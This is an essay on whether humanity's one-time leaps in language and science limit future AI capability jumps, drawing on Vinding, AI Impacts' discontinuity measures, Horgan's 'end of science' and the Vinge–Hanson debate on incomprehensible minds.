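# Whether humanity's leap into science and technology can be repeated, and what that says about future jumps in AI capability

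## What is claimed, and how the size of a leap is measured

Some of the largest gains in human history were firsts, so they cannot happen again. At some point people began to use symbolic language, in which words can stand for things and ideas that are not present. They also began to improve the tools they inherited, which their ancestors had only copied. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace used natural selection to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings. A biologist today can extend or correct their theory but cannot be the first to think of it.

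People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether this limits future gains. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that it does. He writes that symbolic language and accumulating technology took humans from nothing to something, and that later improvements to human knowledge will probably matter less than that change did. He therefore rejects the idea that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees.

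### The comparison with chimpanzees

That idea, the chimp-human analogy, is common among people who write about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, presented it as a scale of intelligence. In everyday life, the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On a scale that also has room for chimpanzees and machines, he wrote, the two are at almost the same point, because their brains share a design and a chimpanzee's is much less similar. A chimpanzee could not tell the two apart, and our descendants might not see much difference either.

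Elon Musk was still using the analogy in an interview that aired in October 2026. According to the Chinese news report *马斯克发出惊人预言* (凤凰网, 2026), he said that chimpanzees could not give humans orders and that humans would likewise struggle to command an AI far cleverer than themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar comparison in a 2015 radio interview, saying that the fate of gorillas depends on what humans do and that machines more intelligent than humans could be very powerful relative to us. In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Brock (2026) objects that this comparison makes listeners picture helplessness without naming the capacities that would cause it.

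The complaint applies both to people who claim that AI will be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees and to people who deny it, because both need to say which distance they mean. Yudkowsky means the distance between brain designs, which could be very different in size from the one Vinding means, between what two species can understand and build.

Forecasters care about the answer because it bears on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a research group's review of arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), notes that humans are vastly more successful in some ways than other hominids, yet little evolutionary time separates them. If a small change in brains produced such a large gain, a small change in a program might do the same, and takeoff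 could be fast. But if the gain came mostly from what people taught one another over thousands of years, there is less reason to expect a similar gain from a better program. Vinding thinks the analogy leads people to overrate the chance of a local takeoff, in which a single system gets far ahead of everything else.

Progress can be fast without being sudden, though. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes a recent shift in the debate, from fast against slow to continuous against discontinuous. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI that can bring economic growth of 50 percent to arrive before AI that can bring 100 percent, probably with years in between. Such growth would be extraordinarily fast but still continuous. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI systems, could also be continuous. AI Impacts points out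 that each step would come only a little faster than the last, though if the growth rate rose quickly enough, people living through it might not be able to tell it from a sudden jump.

### Firsts, refinements and single minds

A zero-to-one step is the first appearance of an ability or kind of knowledge, while a refinement improves an ability or theory that already exists. Vinding's example of refinement is astronomy, where existing physics predicts the motion of the planets so well that a better theory could make the predictions only slightly more accurate. Predicting planetary motion therefore has little headroom (the distance between present performance and the best possible), though other fields may have a great deal.

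A capability jump is a large gain in what a system or civilisation can do within a short time, and it need not come with the first appearance of a technology. Powered aeroplanes began to fly in 1903, but they covered only a few hundred feet at a time and did not make crossing the Atlantic any faster. In 1919, after sixteen years of refinement, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across without stopping, about four times as fast as the record-holding liner. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could make the crossing until its range reached about 1,600 miles, so all those gains in speed reached the Atlantic record at once.

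All of these terms apply to the abilities of both a single mind and a civilisation, and arguments about AI often switch between the two. A person who grew up without teachers or tools would have an ordinary human brain and no physics. What people can do beyond that comes from cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and adds to. Vinding attributes most of the gap between chimpanzees and present-day people to this culture. He presumes that early humans had roughly our potential to learn mathematics and science but nobody to learn them from. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether humans owe their success to far better individual intelligence or to far better group intelligence, which innovations such as language made possible.

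The word "intelligence" makes it easy to confuse the abilities of a brain with those of a civilisation. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017) examines an earlier book by Vinding, which starts from the premise that what people care about in intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had reached much the same definition after collecting 70 definitions. By this definition, a civilisation that can land people on the Moon is more intelligent than one that cannot, even if the brains in both are alike. A ranking of individual brains from chimpanzee to Einstein leaves out that difference.

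### Four measures and one series

The size of a leap depends on the measure used. For example, a quantity such as the number of theorems a machine proves in a year might be 0 in 1900, 1 in 1910, 10 in 1920 and 100 in 1930.

The simplest measure of a step is the new value minus the old. The differences are 1, 9 and 90, so the last step is the largest and the first is the smallest. Measured by ratio, the two later steps tie, because the quantity grows tenfold from 1910 to 1920 and again from 1920 to 1930. The first step, from 0 to 1, is larger than either, because no finite multiple of zero equals one. People loosely call such a ratio infinite.

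AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of 100 or more is large. The group calls a discontinuity "robust" when the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that had grown by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

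The same calculation works on the series. The quantity gained one unit in the ten years to 1910, so the nine units it gained in the next decade equal 90 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the decade itself leaves a discontinuity of 80 years. The result for 1930 depends on which curve the analyst fits to the past. A straight line from 1900 to 1920 rises by half a unit a year, so the 90 new units equal 180 years of progress, and the discontinuity is 170 years. But the analyst could also read the rise from 1 to 10 as exponential growth, which multiplies by a fixed factor in each period. On that curve the value for 1930 is exactly 100, so there is no discontinuity. AI Impacts leans towards exponential curves in doubtful cases, which here makes the step from 1910 to 1920 the largest discontinuity.

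| Step | Difference | Ratio | Years ahead of trend | New kind of ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | infinite | no finite figure | yes |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 10 | 80 | no |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 10 | 0 (exponential) or 170 (straight line) | no |

Real cases swing just as widely. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. Yet the warships that she used to establish the trend had grown along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a definite date, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. (It could hardly have been earlier, since the curve called for ships of unlimited size about that many years later.)

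The measured size of a leap depends as much on the choice of quantity as on the choice of curve. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, when the fastest ships took over a week. Grace notes that ships were still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Progress can also speed up greatly without any discontinuity. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour each year until shortly after the first jet-propelled record, and then by 164 miles per hour each year. Yet AI Impacts found that no record came more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records. A forecaster who looked only for discontinuities would have missed the most important change in that trend.

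The last column of the table records only whether a new kind of ability appeared, regardless of size. Of the four measures, this is the closest to what Vinding means by a leap that cannot recur. But a yes-or-no measure cannot rank one new ability against another, or a new ability against a big refinement of an existing one. The claim that nothing later will match the arrival of language therefore still requires a measure of size.

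The size of a leap in energy use depends heavily on whether it is measured by ratio or by difference. Vinding writes that humans once harvested no energy beyond what they digested and now harvest hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Measured by ratio, no later step can match the first fire, because it started from zero. Measured by difference, almost all of the gain came after the first fire, through refinements. Vinding treats the whole rise from zero to today's total as a single step, which credits the first fire with everything people added later.

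Whether something counts as a new kind of ability also depends on how one describes it. The flight of 1919 can be described as one more improvement in aviation or as the first non-stop crossing of an ocean by aeroplane. Nuclear weapons also fit both descriptions, since they were the first weapons to use fission but followed a thousand years of other explosives. Grace compares explosives by relative effectiveness, which is how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over that thousand years the figure rose from about 0.5 to 2, and in 1945 it jumped to around 4,500. AI Impacts counts this as a discontinuity of some 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight, but finds no clear progress in explosive power for the money. So something physically new can appear as a finite jump on an old scale. The bomb also came long after language and science, so even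 if one first can't be repeated, a different one may still be possible.

### Why AI Impacts sets firsts apart

AI Impacts leaves steps from zero out of its count of discontinuities. One reason is that if a quantity has always been zero, its past rate of progress is zero, and no length of time at that rate would have produced the first unit. In the group's example, the number of Xootr-brand scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, achieving "infinitely many years" of progress in a day. Another reason is that every quantity that starts at zero and ever rises has such a step, and anyone can invent more such quantities by narrowing the description. Counting these steps would not show how often an existing trend turns sharply upwards, which is what the group wants to know when it thinks about AI.

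It does consider an argument that this exclusion leaves out something important, because a new technology may start at a high level. The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but it also raised the most joy that any roller coaster had caused from zero to some positive amount, which could have been of any size. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and no series of tiny ones came before it. Perhaps AGI would likewise raise some important ability from nothing to a high level in a single step.

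AI Impacts replies that an important new trait would also show up on some older, broader measure. If a machine suddenly gained a trait that transformed the economy, its ability to turn resources into profit, which people have long measured, would leap too. That leap would be an ordinary discontinuity, with a size that could be given in years of progress. The group acknowledges that everyone, itself included, may have failed to look properly at how unusual technologies affect very broad measures.

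This reply also provides a test for the human case. If symbolic language was a leap of the size Vinding has in mind, some broad quantity that was already above zero before language, such as the number of people a given area of land could feed, should have shot up when language arrived. By his own account, nothing so abrupt happened, and the gap between early and modern humans widened gradually over thousands of years, fastest in the last few centuries.

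## The argument that great discoveries are made only once (1894 to 1997)

Science is a better place than language to look for signs that the largest breakthroughs run out, because historians can date most of the great scientific theories, while the arrival of language left no written record. Long before anyone applied the idea to AI, several physicists and biologists concluded that such breakthroughs do run out.

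### Michelson and the sixth decimal place

On 2 July 1894 Albert Michelson, later the first American to win a Nobel Prize in physics, addressed a convocation at the University of Chicago. In the address, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, he granted that it was never safe to rule out new marvels, but thought that physicists had probably already found most of the "grand underlying principles" and would advance chiefly by applying them rigorously. He quoted an unnamed "eminent physicist" who expected the future truths of physics to be found in the sixth decimal place. He went further in *Light Waves and Their Uses* (1903), based on lectures he gave in 1899, writing that physicists already knew all the more important "fundamental laws and facts" and that new discoveries were very unlikely ever to supplant them.

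Michelson expected discoveries to continue. He explained that very precise measurements turn up apparent exceptions to most laws, and that these exceptions lead to new facts. Astronomers had found Neptune through small irregularities in the motion of Uranus. Lord Rayleigh had weighed nitrogen from the air, got a slightly odd figure and traced it to an unknown gas, argon. In both cases the old laws survived, and Michelson thought they nearly always would.

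Eighteen months after the Chicago speech, Wilhelm Röntgen announced the discovery of X-rays. Kragh (2012) writes in *A Sense of Crisis* that nobody had expected them. Henri Becquerel found radioactivity a few months later, and J. J. Thomson found the electron in 1897. Röntgen saw a screen glow when it should have stayed dark, and Becquerel developed a photographic plate and found that uranium had darkened it through the wrapping. Neither discovery came from measuring something familiar more precisely. Michelson still repeated his claim in his 1899 lectures, after all three discoveries.

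Small discrepancies did matter, though not in the way he had predicted. Astronomers had known since the late 1850s that Newton's law of gravitation did not quite fit the orbit of Mercury. The error was 43 seconds of arc per century, or about a hundredth of a degree. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained it with general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory. One of Michelson's own experiments had already contradicted the physics of his day. In the 1880s he and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, a medium that physicists thought carried light, and found no sign of it. The University of Chicago's *UChicago names building after pioneering physicist Albert Michelson* notes that the result later supported Einstein's special theory of relativity.

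Millikan (1938), in *Biographical Memoir of Albert Abraham Michelson*, thought that the remark about decimals in Michelson's speech was originally Lord Kelvin's, and recalled that Michelson later "upbraided himself unmercifully" for using it.

This episode, often cited by people who think that science has no end, is weaker evidence for their view than it looks. Some physicists did believe their science was essentially complete, but Kragh finds that this was "hardly the generally held view". In April 1900 Kelvin himself lectured on two "clouds" over the physics of heat and light. One was the failure to detect any motion through the ether. The other was that the accepted theory of gases seemed to work only if molecules were rigid and had no inner parts, but the light they gave off pointed to a complicated inner structure. Physicists resolved the first problem with relativity and the second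 with quantum theory.

So the profession as a whole did not think it had finished. Michelson's mistake shows only that a leading specialist could not tell from inside the field how much was left to discover. Enthusiasts who hoped to derive all of mechanics from electromagnetism made a similar mistake in the first years of the twentieth century, when, Kragh writes, they felt that they were approaching the end of fundamental physics.

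### Feynman's two endings

The best-known analogy for this idea comes from a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at Cornell University in November 1964, published in *The Character of Physical Law* (Feynman, 1965). He compared discovering nature's basic laws to discovering America, which could happen only once. He thought people were lucky to live in the age when these laws were being discovered, and that such an age would never come again. He expected later scientists to have other interests, such as how the laws give rise to living things, or the exploration of planets.

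Feynman described two ways the search might end. Physicists might find all the laws, after which every calculation would agree with every experiment. Or they might explain 99.9 percent of phenomena but keep finding small exceptions, each harder and more expensive to measure than the last, so that progress became slower and duller. He did not think either had happened yet. In the transcript James Clear reproduces, Feynman adds, "I don't mean we're finished." Physicists then had more than four dozen unexplained particles and could not calculate the forces inside an atomic nucleus. They found the theory of those forces about nine years later.

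Feynman's argument works well for geography. Nobody has found a new continent since sailors first sighted Antarctica in 1820, and nobody will, because the size of the Earth is known and explorers have seen all of it. But physicists don't know how many basic laws there are. In 1500 a European sailor could have correctly said that nobody would ever discover America again, while knowing nothing of Australia or Antarctica.

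### Stent and the end of molecular genetics

Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, had watched one field go from mystery to routine within about twenty years. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Stent (1998) recalls that he took up biology after reading the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*, which suggested that heredity might involve unknown laws of physics. Stent hoped to find one. But ordinary chemistry turned out to explain the first puzzle he worked on, a virus that could infect bacteria only after contact with a certain amino acid. By 1961, he writes, biologists had worked out in broad outline how genes copy themselves and how cells use them to make proteins.

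In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), Stent divided this history into four periods. In the classic period, the gene was an abstract concept. In the romantic period, physicists speculated that known laws might not explain it. The dogmatic period began in 1953, when James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix structure of DNA. In the academic period, the field became respectable and dull. Stent then extended the argument to all of science. He held that chemistry and biology had, or soon would have, few deep problems left. Physics was open-ended, but expense would limit it, and physicists were becoming less sure what they were trying to find out. Mathematics was open-ended too, because Kurt Gödel had proved that no consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic can settle every question about arithmetic. But Stent doubted that evolution had equipped the human brain for the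 mathematics of the future.

Richard Dickerson and Max Delbrück, both at the California Institute of Technology, published side-by-side reviews of Stent's *The Coming of the Golden Age*. Delbrück, Stent's former mentor, found the case for an upper limit to progress persuasive. Dickerson complained that Stent used opposite reasons for the same conclusion, arguing that chemistry and biology were at a dead end because their subjects were finite, and physics because its subject was infinite. As Feynman had said, scientists can run out of laws to find or out of means to find them, so the two claims are compatible, but a theory that predicts an end in either case is hard to refute.

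Dickerson's other objection is more damaging. After about 9000 BC, people in the Middle East began to grow crops and keep animals. Someone at the time who measured progress by the number of species tamed would have seen the number rise quickly, then hardly at all, and concluded that progress was over. But the food surplus from farming later supported craftsmen, cities and writing, which that measure left out. Similarly, Stent could be right that biologists would discover how genes copy themselves only once, and still not know what else people would do with the knowledge.

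Other biologists shared Stent's view. About a year after his book came out, the geneticist Bentley Glass gave his farewell address as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Time reported him as saying that the laws of life were "finite in number" and that his own generation had discovered them for all time. However, Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, quotes a group of British experts who judged in 1968 that biology was as dynamic as physics had been in the first 25 years of the century. The two opinions do not really conflict, because by 1925 physicists had relativity and were about to complete quantum mechanics, and they have not found anything as basic since.

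Sydney Brenner, who helped discover how genes send their instructions to the rest of the cell, looked back on the period in *Scientific progress*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 1994. He still thought he and his colleagues had been right to say they had solved molecular biology in outline, but they had not foreseen that routine work would raise important problems of its own. He said biologists had thought at least ten times that they understood how DNA copies itself, and each time they found more to explain, such as how the cell corrects its copying errors.

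Much of the practical gain also came later. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and put it into another. This required no new law of biology, but nobody could have done it in 1961, even though the outline was already complete.

### Horgan's premises

The science journalist John Horgan made the argument about science in general in *The End of Science* (1996), which he based on interviews with leading researchers. He limited it to "pure" science, which seeks understanding for its own sake. What he shares with Feynman and Stent comes down to three premises:

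1. Nature has a finite number of basic laws.
2. Some of the theories that scientists now hold are true, so their successors will extend them without replacing them.
3. Nobody can discover the same law twice.

It follows that the largest discoveries will eventually be used up, but not when. To conclude that the end is near, Horgan also has to claim that scientists have already made most of the great discoveries they ever will. He cannot count the discoveries that are left, so he argues that nobody could check an answer to the remaining deep questions. String theory, for example, describes objects at a scale of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, far below what any conceivable experiment could probe. The cause of the big bang is too remote in space and time to check. The ending he predicts is therefore closer to Feynman's second, in which researchers get stuck, than to the first, in which they finish.

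The objection Horgan met most often was "that's what they thought 100 years ago". In *A Talk by John Horgan* (1997), he replies that the story of complacent Victorian physicists is untrue, since they were still arguing about whether atoms exist. He adds that the American patent official who supposedly resigned because everything had been invented never existed. He thinks the objectors are really reasoning that because science has advanced quickly, it will continue to. But modern science is only a few hundred years old, and its fastest period may be a fluke. The scientist John Platt had made a similar suggestion in *The Step to Man* (1965). He proposed that the recent era of rapid change might be a single historical transformation, though he admitted that earlier forecasts of an end to change had always failed.

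Horgan is right that a few centuries of fast progress do not guarantee more, but they are also too short a period to show that fast progress has ended. When critics told him that answers always raise new questions, he replied that most of the answerable ones concern details, such as when our ancestors began to walk upright. Kelvin's clouds are a reason for caution about that reply. A small error in Mercury's predicted orbit also looked like a detail, and no one could see that it was a deep question until Einstein had explained it.

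### Would later scientists replace today's theories?

A different objection challenges the second premise. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and model solutions that they use to judge which problems are worth working on and what an answer looks like. Most of the time they do what he called normal science, solving puzzles within the paradigm without questioning its basic assumptions. When too many puzzles remain unsolved, the field may enter a crisis and adopt a new paradigm. If that pattern continues, our physics may one day be replaced, as Aristotle's was.

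Horgan answers that people who say this treat science as invention, like music or literature, which can go on forever. If science discovers things that are really there, then "all the great, genuine paradigm shifts" may be behind us. Modern chemists are right about the elements in a way that Aristotle was not. Horgan also finds much less upheaval in recent science than Kuhn's theory suggests, since particle physics still rests on quantum mechanics and genetics has strengthened Darwin's theory.

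But someone can believe that scientists discover truths and still expect revolutions. Newton's law of gravity gives nearly the right answer for every planet, and engineers still use it to send spacecraft between them. Einstein's theory gives almost the same answers from completely different ideas about space and time. Feynman used this case to argue that a tiny change in the predictions can require an enormous change in the ideas. He also held that experiments can prove a theory wrong but never right, because a later experiment may contradict it.

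The second premise is therefore much safer for predictions than for ideas. Physicists may find that space is nothing like what they now suppose, but apples will still fall downwards. They already have grounds to expect a change in their ideas. In his talk to physicists, *The End of Physics?*, Horgan (2025) noted that quantum physics and general relativity are mathematically incompatible. At least one of these theories cannot be final, even though both are on his list of discoveries that nobody will surpass.

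### Evolutionary theory as a test

Horgan needs a way to measure discoveries to claim that later ones are smaller. He admitted in 1997 that his book had not explained what "fundamental" meant when it claimed that nothing as fundamental as quantum mechanics or evolution would come again. He then proposed that a fact or theory is fundamental in proportion to how widely it applies in space and time. As far as anyone knows, quantum mechanics and general relativity have applied everywhere since the universe began. Biological theories rank lower because they apply only to life on one planet over the past 3.5 billion years. Even so, Horgan agrees with the philosopher Daniel Dennett that natural selection is the best single idea anyone has ever had. He writes that all biology since Darwin has in a way been normal science.

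Vinding later used Darwin's theory as a similar example, and the claim can be checked against what biologists have found since. Besides natural selection, the theory included common descent, the idea that living things share ancestors and are related like the branches of a tree.

**The modern synthesis.** Darwin had no good account of heredity. Many of his contemporaries thought that offspring blend their parents' traits, as paints mix. If so, and if mates pair at random, the variation in a population (measured by its variance) halves every generation. After ten generations only about a thousandth would be left, and selection would have almost nothing to choose from. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas had shown that parents pass on separate units, now called genes, which do not blend. Between about 1918 and the 1940s, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane, Sewall Wright and others combined Mendel's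 genes with Darwin's selection and calculated how fast a useful gene would spread. Their work refined Darwin's theory but also rescued it, because around 1900 many biologists had doubted that selection could do what he claimed.

Watson and Crick showed that DNA's double helix consists of two matching strands, each of which can serve as a template for copying the other. Horgan writes that this merely revealed how heredity works at the molecular level and required no significant revision of the synthesis. The New Atlantis' *The Evangelist of Molecular Biology* quotes a reviewer who placed their 1953 paper in a very small class with Einstein's papers of 1905. Horgan is right that the double helix left natural selection unchanged, but it answered the separate question of how a molecule can store and copy hereditary information, which nobody had answered before. That makes it a zero-to-one step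 of its own. Since every known cell keeps its genes in DNA, the discovery applies about as widely as Darwin's theory does.

**Neutral theory.** In 1968 the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the DNA changes that spread through a species are neither useful nor harmful, and spread by chance. A population of N individuals with two copies of each gene has 2N copies. If each copy has a chance u of a neutral mutation per generation, the population produces 2Nu new mutations per generation. Because none has an advantage, each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. Multiplying the two gives u, so neutral changes build up at the neutral mutation rate, whatever the size of the population. Biologists can therefore use the number of differences between two species to estimate roughly how long ago they split.

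Kimura's theory explained a great deal of molecular change without natural selection, though biologists still dispute how much. Like Darwin, he attributed eyes and wings to selection, and Darwin himself had written that selection would not affect variations that were neither useful nor harmful. The theory therefore limited the scope of Darwin's explanation and accounted for changes he had not explained.

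**Endosymbiosis.** Animal and plant cells contain mitochondria, small bodies that release energy from food. In 1967 Lynn Margulis revived an old and unpopular idea, that mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that settled inside another cell. Mitochondria have their own DNA, and biologists found that its sequences resemble bacterial DNA more than the DNA of the surrounding cell. The parts of plant cells that capture sunlight have a similar origin. An evolutionary tree whose branches only divide cannot show two lines of descent merging, yet such a merger produced the type of cell that makes up all animals, plants and fungi. Endosymbiosis was the first good explanation of where such cells came from. It covers less of life than Darwin's theory because it leaves out the bacteria that did not merge, and natural selection is still needed to explain why the partnership lasted.

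**Horizontal gene transfer.** Around 1960, researchers in Japan found that dysentery bacteria could give bacteria of other species resistance to several antibiotics at once. When biologists began to read whole genomes in the 1990s, they saw that microbes had swapped genes throughout their history. Two genes in one bacterium can have different ancestries, so no single tree records the descent of both. Microbes were the only life for most of Earth's history, so this is the largest of the five corrections to Darwin's picture of common descent. Natural selection still holds, because it affects which of the transferred genes persist.

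None of the five discoveries displaced natural selection, and to that extent Horgan's claim holds. But his measure, breadth of application, does not support his ranking, because DNA and neutral change are also found wherever there is life and so apply about as broadly as natural selection. Darwin stands apart because he explained why living things look designed, which had seemed to need a designer. Nobody else can be the first to explain that, but someone could still be the first to explain how life began or how brains produce consciousness, and either achievement would be comparable to Darwin's. Horgan also regards these as great questions, so his case in biology depends on their being unanswerable. The history of the field since Darwin does not show that they are.

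Margulis and other scientists discussed Horgan's thesis on a panel in New York in November 1996. In *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?*, Horgan recalls her calling him a very nice guy who "wrote a very bad book". Thomas Eisner, an insect expert on the panel, objected that Horgan equated science with the search for universal truths. Much of biology concerns things that only one or a few species do, such as the dances honeybees use to direct one another to food. Biologists could keep making such discoveries for generations, and Horgan did not deny it.

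### What has happened since

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were fainter, and so farther away, than they would be if gravity were slowing the expansion of the universe. This meant the expansion was speeding up. Horgan concedes that of all later discoveries this one comes closest to contradicting him. It should rank very high by his own definition, since it concerns the whole universe. But Einstein had put a term into his equations in 1917 that could describe such an acceleration, and astronomers could fit the new measurements by giving that term a value above zero. Mathematically, the discovery was therefore a refinement. Nobody yet knows what the term stands for physically, and an explanation might turn out to be a first.

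Apart from that, Horgan thinks his forecast has held up, and some of the people he criticised now accept parts of it. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in Backreaction's *Book review* (2018), agreed that fundamental science had not progressed, though she disputed parts of his argument and believed there was more to find. Still, three decades without a great discovery are not long by the standard of his own examples. In 2015 he listed the Sun-centred system, evolution, quantum mechanics, relativity and the big bang. Copernicus published in 1543 and Darwin in 1859, so 316 years separate the first two. Adding Newton's laws of 1687 would still leave gaps of 144 and 172 years. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the present, because far more people now do research, and thirty years without a great discovery represent much more work than they did around 1900. By Kragh's estimate, the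 whole world had between 1,200 and 1,500 academic physicists then.

In 2002 Horgan backed his view by betting the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory of physics. He won, which is good evidence against predictions that such a theory would come soon, such as Stephen Hawking's suggestion in 1981 that it might arrive by 1999. It is weaker evidence that the theory will never come, because eighteen years would often be too short for even a correct theory to win the prize. Peter Higgs and François Englert proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964 and received their prize in 2013.

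In November 2025 Horgan told the physicists that he had become more hopeful about their field, because quantum computers might revive the exchange between theory and experiment that drove physics in the early twentieth century. He was "reluctantly sticking" to his prediction that physics would never explain why we exist, but hoped he was wrong. But three months later, in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, Horgan (2026) wrote that his book "wasn't gloomy enough". He cited evidence that new papers and patents break with earlier work less often than they used to, and he doubted that AI would bring cures for cancer or solve the mysteries of the cosmos.

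That last doubt goes beyond the argument of his book, which is about basic laws. He has generally avoided predictions about applied science, and in 1996 he grouped mathematics with literature as something that might never end. Large jumps in capability can come from known laws. Physicists needed no new basic law to explain nuclear fission, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938. Less than seven years later, fission produced the biggest jump in the history of explosives.

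## Whether greater minds would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals (1993 to 2011)

Stent allowed one exception to his forecast of an end to progress, the arrival of a mind greater than the human mind. Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew attention to that exception in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because people's existing models of the world would stop working at that point.

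Vinge's main argument compared the arrival of greater minds with the rise of humans. Animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can imagine several courses of action and reject the bad ones without trying them, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that could simulate actions in this way much faster than people would make the future as different from the human past "as we humans are from the lower animals".

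He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely ran fast. Strong superhumanity would take more than speed, though he found it hard to describe. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life would ever add up to a human insight if a dog's mind ran at very high speed. If not, extra time cannot make up for some differences between minds, and a future mind might differ from ours in the same way.

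### Goldfish and Mark Twain

The best-known form of the comparison is also Vinge's. Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, records him saying in 2008 that a goldfish could not understand their interview. Vinge liked to contrast the goldfish with Mark Twain, who would catch up within a day or two if a time machine brought him to the present. Twain would lack only information, whereas no amount of information would help the goldfish. Vinge claimed that after the Singularity people would be in the goldfish's position. He told Wired, in *Singular Visionary*, that things beyond that point were "completely unknowable".

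The economist Robin Hanson attacked this idea in *Incomprehensible Minds*, a mailing-list post of 22 July 1998. Hanson (1998) argued that if a superintelligence were as incomprehensible to people as people are to ants, the sciences of mind, such as neuroscience and AI, must have failed terribly. Their concepts apply to humans, animals and computers alike, so people can use them to imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and work out which of these they would want to build and which would do well in competition. The details are hard to predict, but anyone who believes in incomprehensible minds has to claim that creatures outside this zoo will appear before people have built much of what is in it, and that only the creatures outside it will matter.

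Two months later Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea. By his account in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people, and 13 sent comments. Stent was invited but did not comment. In his own comment, which Vinding quotes, Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding. A mind that can think abstractly, and knows a good deal about minds in general, should be able to grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than itself. On this view, humans have already taken the zero-to-one step to abstract thought, and a greater mind could only go further in the same direction.

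In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. He offered a milder one, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively less understandable than past progress. He also described a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because an enormous unconscious system sorted information before it reached the part that made decisions. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to the milder wording. But Vinge returned to the strong claim. He told Orban that he was more inclined than most people to think nobody could see past the Singularity, and in a later essay Vinge (2010) wrote that people still knew no more about the world after it, because the intelligence of its leading players would be beyond us.

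Hanson was right that humans are not in the goldfish's position, since people, unlike goldfish, have several theories of minds. His argument is weaker support for the claim that abstract thought is the last step of its kind, because a creature that had taken only the first of two such steps would probably think its mind as general as we think ours. Hanson partly acknowledged this when he wrote that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

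Partial understanding can also leave out nearly everything. One participant in the 1998 debate pointed out that a butterfly copes with people quite well by treating them as large animals to avoid. That view is accurate and keeps butterflies alive, but it leaves out things like cities and marriage.

### What physics can say about a mind the size of a solar system

In 2010 the technologist and author Ramez Naam argued more concretely against the idea that greater minds would be unknowable. He chose the most extreme example he could think of, a Matrioshka Brain, which is a computer that surrounds a star and runs on all its light. Naam said he could describe its limits mathematically because it would still have to obey the laws of physics. Vinding later borrowed this passage, along with Hanson's.

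In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so a Matrioshka Brain around it, working at room temperature, could erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. If it sent a question to a similar machine at the nearest other star, light would take more than eight years to carry the question there and the answer back. Greater intelligence could not shorten the wait unless today's physics is wrong.

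Naam also drew on economics, evolutionary theory and game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose). Even a Matrioshka Brain has finite resources, so he expected the patterns of information inside it to compete for them and to evolve parasites and partnerships like those in nature. This prediction is less secure than the physical ones because it assumes many patterns with different interests. A single system that controlled all its own parts might be able to prevent such competition.

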